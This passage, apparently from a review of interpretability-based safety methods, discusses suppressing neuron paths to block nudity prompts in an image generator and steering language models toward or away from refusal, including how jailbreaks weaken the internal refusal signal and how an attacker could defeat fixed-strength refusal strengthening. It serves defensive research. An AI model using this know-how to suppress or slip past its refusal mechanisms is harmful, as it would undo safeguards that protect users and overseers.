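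Most of the evidence for the path itself comes from an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. Suppressing the path raised the share of blocked nudity prompts from 82.2% to 99.2%, while suppressing random paths of similar strength lowered it to 68.7%. Shi and colleagues did not report this random-path control for the language models. In both kinds of model, suppressing the path worked better than suppressing only the starting neurons.

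Shi and colleagues describe the method as severing the path. Setting $\lambda = 1$ does this by reducing the activations to zero, and it blocked 92.8% of the nudity prompts. The main result uses $\lambda = 2$, which multiplies the activations by −1 and so reverses the signal instead of cutting it. Much of the gain came from removing the signal, but the last 6.4 percentage points came from pushing the model the opposite way, as content steering does.

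Choosing the wrong starting layer was harmful. Two other selection rules gave rates of about 64%, compared with 82.2% without any defence. According to the official lay summary of *TraceRouter*, the results need broader replication.

### Why suppressing a refusal is an easier test

The studies that compare whole-layer directions with experts measure how well each can suppress refusals. A developer wants the reverse, and a method that is good at one may be bad at the other. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal signal reaches 4, and the signal is 6 for a plain harmful request, 3 for a jailbreak version and 1 for a harmless request. Subtracting either 3 or 5 stops all refusals, so the exact amount doesn't matter as long as the text stays coherent.

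Strengthening has to be selective. Adding less than 1 leaves the jailbreak working, and adding 3 or more makes the model refuse the harmless request. If a better jailbreak lowers its signal to 1.5, the useful range shrinks from 1–3 to 2.5–3. If the signal falls below 1, no fixed amount works, so an attacker can defeat the strengthening without altering the intervention.

Kompella and Mahajan found a useful range in Sarvam-30B, where steering converted 65% of the harmful requests to refusals, along with 4% of the harmless ones. But the harmful requests were translated rather than disguised, and the model still represented them as harmful. A jailbreak that weakened this representation would narrow the range.

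The suppression results are better evidence about where refusal is located in the model. If refusal depended on a few experts with distinctive routing, directions from those experts should have worked about as well as the whole layer's in every model, and routing counts should have identified those experts. Neither happened, which counts against defences that guard a short list of experts. The results don't show that content steering is the better defence, because none of these studies used both routing and content interventions to steer the same model towards refusal, matched them on over-refusal, and then tested each against an attacker optimising against it.
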